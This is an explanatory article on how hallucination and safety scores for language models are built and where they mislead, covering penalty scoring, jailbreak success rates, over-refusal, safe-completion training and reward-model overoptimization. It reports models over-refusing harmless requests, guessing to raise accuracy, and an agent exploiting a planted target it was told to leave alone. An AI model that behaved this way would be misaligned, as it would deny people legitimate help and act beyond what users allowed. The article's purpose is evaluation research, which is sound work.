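$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t.$$

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A target of 0 gives no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy scoring. On the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only for targets below about 0.04.

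Deducting points for errors is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues also propose telling the model the penalty, and doing so in established benchmarks instead of special tests for hallucination. If the evaluator keeps the penalty hidden, a model that guesses more scores higher at low penalties and one that abstains more scores higher at high penalties, so the ranking depends on the penalty the evaluator chooses. One model could score highest at every penalty if the evaluator stated it, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

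Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

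The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive because the model had two attempts at each question. The researchers changed the safeguard for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. They also report a more informative result: GPT-5-mini, which abstained so often in the table above, became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompts stated the scoring. This suggests that o4-mini's two-point lead came from its willingness to guess.

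### Who sets the target, and whether models can follow it

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They acknowledge that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but that working this out for every question, use and group of users is impractical. They accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them. This is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, but chatbot users hardly ever state a target, so the developer still has to choose how cautious the model should be by default.

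Models already have such defaults. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's default from the probabilities the model gave its answers, corrected to match how often it was right. When the instructions gave no target, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. It shifted from mostly abstaining to mostly answering over a range of roughly 10 points on either side. An evaluator would consider this default too cautious if their target were 50% and not cautious enough if it were 90%.

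A stated target helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, with $1-\tau$ points for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where $\tau$ is the target. At a target of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores $-0.85$. According to the paper, this gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right times but doesn't ensure that it can.

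Attempts to train models to follow confidence targets have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that varied the target during training and included it in the prompt, but hallucination rates stayed largely the same whatever the target. The paper also cites an argument that one model has too little capacity to behave optimally at every penalty, contrary to the hope that a single model could do best at all of them.

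In the *Nature* experiment, all four models abstained more as the target rose, but without the safeguard, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

The scoring also reduces every response to right, wrong or "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" may be a sensible answer to a question about a birthday, but it fits none of these categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories don't allow for hedging, omitted details or errors of different sizes.

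### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses a fixed penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models have no web access, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A model judge marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the respective counts, the main results are

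$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score is the penalty rule with $L=1$, or a confidence target of 0.5. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it is a poor measure of how reliable a model's answers are. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had 39% and 81%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Despite the large difference in hallucination rates, the two models' answers were about equally reliable: of those that were either right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

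A model can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining almost every time it would otherwise be wrong. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That rate means the model abstained or gave a partly correct answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues point out that the net score has a similar weakness, since a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. The most cautious model in their test still attempted 42% of the questions.

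Net scores have risen a great deal since launch, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

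The published figures are enough to work out the approximate mix of answers for two of these models:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 11% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

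Artificial Analysis removed questions from version 1.1 that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so a drop between the old version and the new one isn't evidence that a model has got worse. The company also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests models haven't gained much from memorising the public ones.

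### HalluHard and answers with citations

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test one short fact at a time, but people often want an explanation several paragraphs long. HalluHard covers such requests with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim.

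For the first three subjects, a judging program picks out individual claims, fetches the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs where necessary, and decides whether they support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail on either reference or content. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it installs or imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist or in a way it doesn't allow. Fan and colleagues tested models from late 2025, with these results for the two they ran with web search:

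| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The average combines a share of claims in three subjects with a share of whole responses in the fourth, so it is neither a per-claim nor a per-response rate. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and a model without web access has to cite sources from memory. An average of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote was false.

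Search fixed most of the reference failures. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but its content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus 4.5's content failures fell much more, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains the difference. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs it couldn't open, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias.

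The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims by hand. The judge's decisions matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. All these claims came from ten responses to research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

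In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates also rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first response appeared again later. Rates fell in programming, probably because users' questions narrow from building a program to fixing one function.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models often abstained on the invented items but guessed about the real ones, perhaps because their training data contained traces of them. A test with only invented items would therefore make models look more careful than they are. GPT-5.2 abstained more often in thinking mode, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often in that mode.

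### Why longer answers carry more errors

An answer with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. If each of $n$ claims has the same independent probability $q$ of being false, then

$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$, the chance that a claim is false, is 2%, an answer with 5 claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, one with 20 claims has a 33% chance, and one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. The share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim can therefore rank two versions differently. Suppose one version writes 20 claims per answer with 2% of them false, and another writes 10 claims with 3% false. The first has a lower error rate per claim, but 33% of its answers contain an error, compared with 26% for the second.

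Both rates can mislead. A version can lower its share of false claims by adding obvious truths. If an answer has one error among ten claims, adding ten obvious truths cuts the share from 10% to 5%, although the reader is no better informed. In the share of answers with an error, a long report with one wrong date counts the same as a report that is wrong throughout.

Real errors aren't independent, either. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 models the same factual questions separately and as parts of a longer request. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone, then get it wrong in an account of his life. A low error rate on short questions, such as SimpleQA's, therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in long answers. Accuracy also changed with a fact's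 position in the answer, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs. If errors cluster, fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts, but those answers contain more errors.

In a real example from HalluHard, the hallucination rate fell even though longer answers contained more errors. Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions. The rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the answers became more detailed, and the number of claims available for judging rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Multiplying the rate by the number of claims gives about 550 unsupported claims at low effort and 650 at high effort. The real increase may be larger, because the researchers judged at most five claims from each response.

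### OpenAI's three prompt sets

OpenAI measures factual errors in its own releases on three sets of prompts, described in the August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. The factuality-heavy set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The user-flagged set contains conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. The high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A model judge with web access looks for errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one.

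These prompts are closer to what people ask than SimpleQA's, and running two versions on the same set gives a fair indication of which makes fewer errors on that kind of request. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, and warns that the rates don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in general. A relative change doesn't show how often a model is wrong either. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. A cut from 50% to 20% and a cut from 5% to 2% are both 60%, but a user would notice the first much more.

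The user-flagged set probably contains too many obvious mistakes and too few plausible ones. Users can report only the errors they notice, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most errors even when they were looking for them. If the flagged conversations came from an older version, the set also favours its replacement, because it contains only prompts on which the older version failed and omits those on which only the replacement fails.

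Small differences on any of the sets also depend on the judge. HalluHard's judge, which searched the web, disagreed with human annotators on about one content decision in eight. If a judge makes more mistakes on one version's style of answer than on another's, it can create or hide a difference between the versions.

None of the three sets shows how much useful information a version left out to avoid errors. Reporting both the share of responses with an error and the share of claims that are false helps a little. If the first falls while the second stays the same, the new version is probably just writing shorter answers.

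## What a safety score measures

A version can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, and it can improve a safety score in the same way. Evaluators usually test safety by sending a version risky prompts and checking its answers against a policy, the developer's written rules on what a model may produce. The unsafe-response rate is

$$\text{Unsafe-response rate} = \frac{\text{answers that break the policy}}{\text{answers to risky prompts}}.$$

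Developers often publish the share of answers that don't break the policy, so that higher is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls this figure "not_unsafe", and a score of 1 means no answer broke the policy.

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that obtain harmful help. It depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The risk builds up over attempts, as it does over the claims in a long answer, so an attack that rarely works can still succeed if repeated often enough. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore lets attackers adjust their approach during the conversation and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a series.

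The result also depends on who wrote the attacks and for which model. In the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, withstood 97.3%. But OpenAI produced the attacks with programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was likely to do badly. Half the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. The comparison is good evidence that Astra resists the kind of attack that defeated Sol, but weaker evidence that it will resist attacks designed for it.

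### Why safety needs two numbers

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a version declines as if they were harmful, so it is measured on different prompts from those that test how the version handles harmful requests.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Unsafe response | Correct refusal |
| Harmless request | Useful answer | Over-refusal |

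The unsafe-response rate and the attack success rate both come from the first row. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on both, and the problem would show up only in its over-refusal rate, which would be 100%. OpenAI accepts that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything" in its post on the training method it introduced with GPT-5. An evaluator therefore needs at least one number from each row. On its evaluations page, OpenAI pairs "not_unsafe" with "not_overrefuse", which checks that the model complied with a benign request.

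GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, withstood 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks in the Astra card, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

### Testing for over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, evaluators need harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, from 2023, is an early collection of such requests. OR-Bench is a later one, and its harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains requests closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

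The simplest score is a count of refusals, but safety training can also make a model answer a harmless question less fully. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both effects. They compared four open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, with copies whose weights had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse. They took 100 prompts from each of the three collections and tested the models on them in English and in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai translations. A model judge chose the more helpful of the two answers. They call the share of comparisons that the edited copy won the "Safety Cost".

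On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals accounted for most of the loss of helpfulness. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the two copies' refusal rates were much closer, with almost no difference in most settings, but the judge still found a loss of helpfulness that counting refusals would miss. When both copies answered, the judge's preference depended mainly on how practical and complete the answers were.

Yoon and colleagues also found that over-refusal was generally higher outside English. Qwen3 had low over-refusal in some languages, but its safety training was also less effective there, which left users more exposed to harmful answers. A low over-refusal rate can therefore result from weak safety training, just as a low unsafe-response rate can result from refusing too much.

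Two equally helpful models would each win about half of the comparisons, or fewer if the judge allowed ties, so a Safety Cost of 40% wouldn't mean that 40% of the answers had got worse. Safety Cost is more useful for comparing languages than for estimating the total loss of helpfulness.

### Requests without an agreed label

In the two-by-two table, every request is either harmful or harmless, but many requests are dual-use, meaning that the information has both legitimate and dangerous applications. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same information, the electrical details of remotely igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other asks bluntly how to do it. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

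Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI sorted their test prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and they acknowledge that these labels are subjective. For example, a request to "exploit this buffer overflow", a common programming flaw, could come from an attacker or from someone testing their own system. The team's automatic classifier tended to be strict and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

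How an evaluator labels the requests can determine the score. Suppose a version declines 60 of 100 dual-use requests and answers the other 40 in full. From the same answers, an evaluator who considers the requests harmful will report an unsafe-response rate of 40%, while one who considers them harmless will report an over-refusal rate of 60%.

More information about the user can settle some cases, but then the correct label varies by user. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes may be under 18, and gives verified security teams access to cyber capabilities that it withholds from the public. In some of its tests on self-harm and violence, the user's intention becomes clear only over the whole conversation.

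Developers also change their policies. OpenAI used to have its models refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing, as well as requests that closely resembled them. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how cars are usually stolen is now acceptable, but detailed instructions are not. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Because the same answer can violate an old policy but not a new one, an evaluator has to apply the same policy to both versions to compare them fairly.

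### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its training along with its policy. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply fully or decline. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

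$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1, and is high if the answer either does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. Here are some invented values for a dual-use request:

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
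| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overview with some details that slightly break the policy | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

Multiplying the scores prevents the model from earning a high reward by refusing everything or by giving dangerous help. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the formula doesn't enforce the policy that strictly. In the last row, the gain in helpfulness outweighs a mild violation. How often this happens in training depends on how heavily the safety grader marks down mild violations.

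To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 (refusal training) and GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training). They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and used a reasoning model to grade the answers.

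In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones, though it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The controlled pair is better evidence about the training method, and its gains are smaller.

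Helpfulness also rose, most on malicious prompts, where the controlled safe-completion version gained more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale explains much of this gain because it gives a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative 3. A version that adds advice or an alternative to its refusals therefore gains a point or two without carrying out any more harmful requests. The gain doesn't establish whether people who had asked for something harmful found the advice useful.

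The researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe answers so that dangerous help earned no credit, so the average can cover different prompts for each version. A version that gave excellent safe answers to half the prompts and dangerous answers to the rest would still score 4 out of 4. Readers need the safety rate next to the helpfulness score.

An external panel checked the automatic grades by comparing pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five people compared each pair, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names. The first column of figures below combines "safe" and "borderline safe" ratings. In the second column, the remaining comparisons were ties.

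| Version | Rated safe | Preferred as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The human ratings support the main claim that safe-completion training made answers more helpful without making them less safe. The panel's agreement with the grader is reassuring because the panel used its own idea of safety. However, ordinary readers may not recognise which details would help someone commit a crime, much as crowdworkers overlook factual errors.

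The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the old approach. It leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged and tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### The safe completion rate in system cards

OpenAI's system cards adopted the term "safe completion" during 2026. The GPT-5.6 card from July reports "not_unsafe", while the Astra card from September reports a "safe completion rate", which checks that the model's response and actions are not disallowed. Despite its name, this rate doesn't include the helpfulness half of the training reward. A bare refusal contains nothing disallowed, so it would presumably count as a safe completion.

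The Astra card reports helpfulness on legitimate requests in a separate chart, which plots it against the safe handling of harmful ones. According to OpenAI, Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary or judgmental caveats. Readers need both results to tell a safer version from one that merely refuses more, and the table of safe completion rates gives only the safety result.

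The safety prompts are deliberately difficult, like OpenAI's prompt sets for factual errors, so the rates don't show how often a model misbehaves in normal use. In its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because the policies, graders and data change.

### The evidence-sufficiency study

A clinical study from July 2026 shows how much useful behaviour a one-sided safety score can miss. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 300 medical questions and cases, many of them with relevant information missing. Each model answered every item twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a cautionary one. The cautionary prompt instructed the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, decide whether it had enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or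 treatment if it didn't.

The safety measure was "unsafe overconfidence", which broadly means giving a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient evidence. It fell from 49.3% of answers to 24.7%. But the measure counts every abstention as safe, even when the case contains enough information for a diagnosis. Afrasyab therefore ran a separate test on 330 pairs of answers to complete cases with a known diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

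The effects varied widely between models:

| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, standard prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, cautionary prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest safety gain, with a modest loss of accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-largest gain, but its share of correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%. The safety scores alone would make the prompt look like a success for both models.

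The overall fall of 30 points also overstates the fall for a typical model. The four changes in the table average about 19 points. If those changes are accurate, more than two-fifths of the 330 pairs must have come from Gemini, and that large share makes the combined figure much worse.

The size of the safety gain also depended on the judge. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 points when Afrasyab's main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. Of 3,534 responses that both judges graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone labelled 1,147 as unsafe, and Sonnet alone labelled 15. Even on complete cases, GPT-5.4-nano labelled 64% of the answers to the standard prompt as unsafely overconfident.

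Physicians who reviewed samples of the answers mostly agreed with Sonnet. In a balanced sample of 120 answers, GPT-5.4-nano labelled 44% unsafe, compared with 6.7% for the majority of the physicians. In another sample, which Afrasyab chose to contain more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. Its rates are far too high to take literally, and six cases are too few to show that it rarely misses a dangerous answer.

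The direction of the change is better supported, since both judges found an improvement. In a control experiment, Afrasyab kept the cautionary prompt's headings but told the models to commit to an answer, and unsafe overconfidence rose to 79.8%, from 46.7% with the standard prompt. GPT-5.4-nano's judgments therefore depended on the answers' content, not just their headings. The accuracy results have less support because they come from a single model judge whose ratings no physician checked.

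Afrasyab's study shows that this safety measure rewards abstention whether or not the model should have answered. The study changed the prompt, not the models' weights, so it is not evidence about what fine-tuning does. But a fine-tuned version that abstained more often would benefit in the same way.

### Severity and rare failures

An unsafe-response rate usually counts every violation equally. Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, based on the possible damage and its likelihood. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If one version had an unsafe-response rate of 10% and o3's severity, 4.3% of all its answers would be moderately or highly harmful. A version with a 20% rate and GPT-5 Thinking's severity would give fewer such answers, at 2.9%.

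Combining categories causes a similar problem. On the difficult prompts in the GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored 0.708 for gore and 0.973 for sexual content involving minors. The gore policy covers graphic descriptions, while help with real violence falls under another category. Most people would consider a failure on gore much less serious than one on sexual content involving minors, but a simple average gives the two equal weight.

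Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a test of 1,000 typical turns has a 92% chance of finding no violations, but a widely used chatbot would produce about 8,600 over 100 million turns.

OpenAI based its estimate on a simulation that took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the final answer with a new one from Sol, and labelled the results with a program. The simulation predicted about the same overall level of violations as for GPT-5.5, with disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The simulation covered only text conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it can't account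 for how people change their behaviour once they have the new model.

### Protections outside the model

OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model alone. In the finished product, other programs can block an answer while the model is writing it, scan conversations, or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. The test results therefore don't measure how often the product gives unsafe responses. When OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August 2026, the model differed significantly from its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI added a protection outside the model to prevent graphic erotic material.

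These protections can also block harmless requests. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and can cause difficulties for legitimate users. OpenAI lets those users retry their prompts on a less capable model. An over-refusal test on the model alone would miss these blocked requests. A buyer who wants to know how the product behaves needs to test it with its protections on. A developer comparing two fine-tuned versions also needs results without them, because a strong filter could hide a fault in the model.

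### Actions taken by agents

Agents are models that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, to carry out tasks. An agent may delete something important during a task and still end with a harmless message. The Astra card therefore includes tests that grade the agent's actions as well as its final response.

An agent can score well on some safety tests by doing nothing, just as a chatbot can by declining every request. The GPT-5.6 card reports a test of whether an agent can do a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding such damage, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, but an agent that did nothing would score 1. OpenAI therefore also reports how often the agent both avoided the damage and completed the task correctly. Both models scored 0.44 on that measure.

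Agents can also cause harm that nobody requested, which a table sorted by harmful and harmless requests leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though rarely. In a later test on difficult cybersecurity problems, OpenAI planted a target that the models were meant to leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases, while the GPT-6 models never did. Tests of how a model responds to harmful requests would not detect this behaviour, because the user had assigned a legitimate problem.

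## Why fine-tuning can improve one measure and worsen another

When a new version improves on one measure and worsens on another, the developer needs to know whether the improvement made the loss unavoidable or a fault in the training caused it, because only a loss caused by a fault can be fixed without giving up the improvement.

### Trade-offs and side effects

Suppose one version of a model scores 60 for helpfulness and 95 for safety, and the next scores 70 and 85. The loss of safety is a trade-off if the developer could not have made a safer version that was equally helpful. It is a side effect if better training would have produced a version scoring 70 and 95. Many losses are a mixture of the two. If the safest version possible at 70 for helpfulness scores 92 for safety, seven of the ten lost points are a side effect and three are a trade-off.

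In symbols, let $H$ and $S$ be the two scores and $V$ the set of versions the developer is able to make. The greatest safety available at a helpfulness of at least $h$ is $S^*(h) = \max\{S(v) : v \in V,\ H(v) \geq h\}$, and the loss divides into two parts:

$$S(\text{old}) - S(\text{new}) = \underbrace{S(\text{old}) - S^*(H(\text{new}))}_{\text{trade-off}} + \underbrace{S^*(H(\text{new})) - S(\text{new})}_{\text{side effect}}.$$

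The first part is negative if the developer could have improved both measures at once. The split depends on $V$, which depends on the developer's methods, data, budget and model size. A loss that one developer cannot avoid may be a side effect for another with better data.

Nobody can list every version that training could produce, so it is easier to prove that a loss is a side effect than that it is a trade-off. A single version that keeps the gain without the loss proves a side effect. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of a trade-off, since another method might succeed. A negative correlation between two measures across many versions is also weak evidence of a trade-off, because all of them may fall short of what better training could reach. The most useful experiments remove a suspected cause and check whether the loss disappears while the gain remains. A small loss may be neither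 a side effect nor a trade-off, since two runs of the same training can differ by chance.

### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

In preference training, the more strongly developers optimize a language model for high scores from the reward model, the more the reward model's mistakes matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in an early experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

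Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and used the gold model to check the results. The score from the small model kept rising, but the score from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

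They tried two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The gold score, counted from zero at the starting model, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions). The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at twice the distance of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. The researchers chose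 the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. If half the variation in its scores were ordinary noise, about half of any apparent gain would be false, but the true score would still rise. There must also be another cause, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

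Most of this looks like a side effect. A developer who stops training at the peak gets a better model than one who continues, and gives up only a higher score from a faulty predictor. More data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not. A penalty on drift, like the one in InstructGPT's training formula, had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

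The gold model predicts labellers' preferences, not truth or safety. The experiment therefore explains how training for approval can eventually lower approval, which a developer would notice in the win rate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed, a problem that a win rate would not have revealed.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports a similar limit. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of them. The two reward models gave it similar scores for roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the scores diverged. To address this, the researchers collected fresh comparisons of their newest models' answers about once a week and retrained. In a test with equal amounts of data and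 the same settings, crowdworkers clearly preferred the version trained on a mixture that included fresh comparisons.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with direct preference methods.

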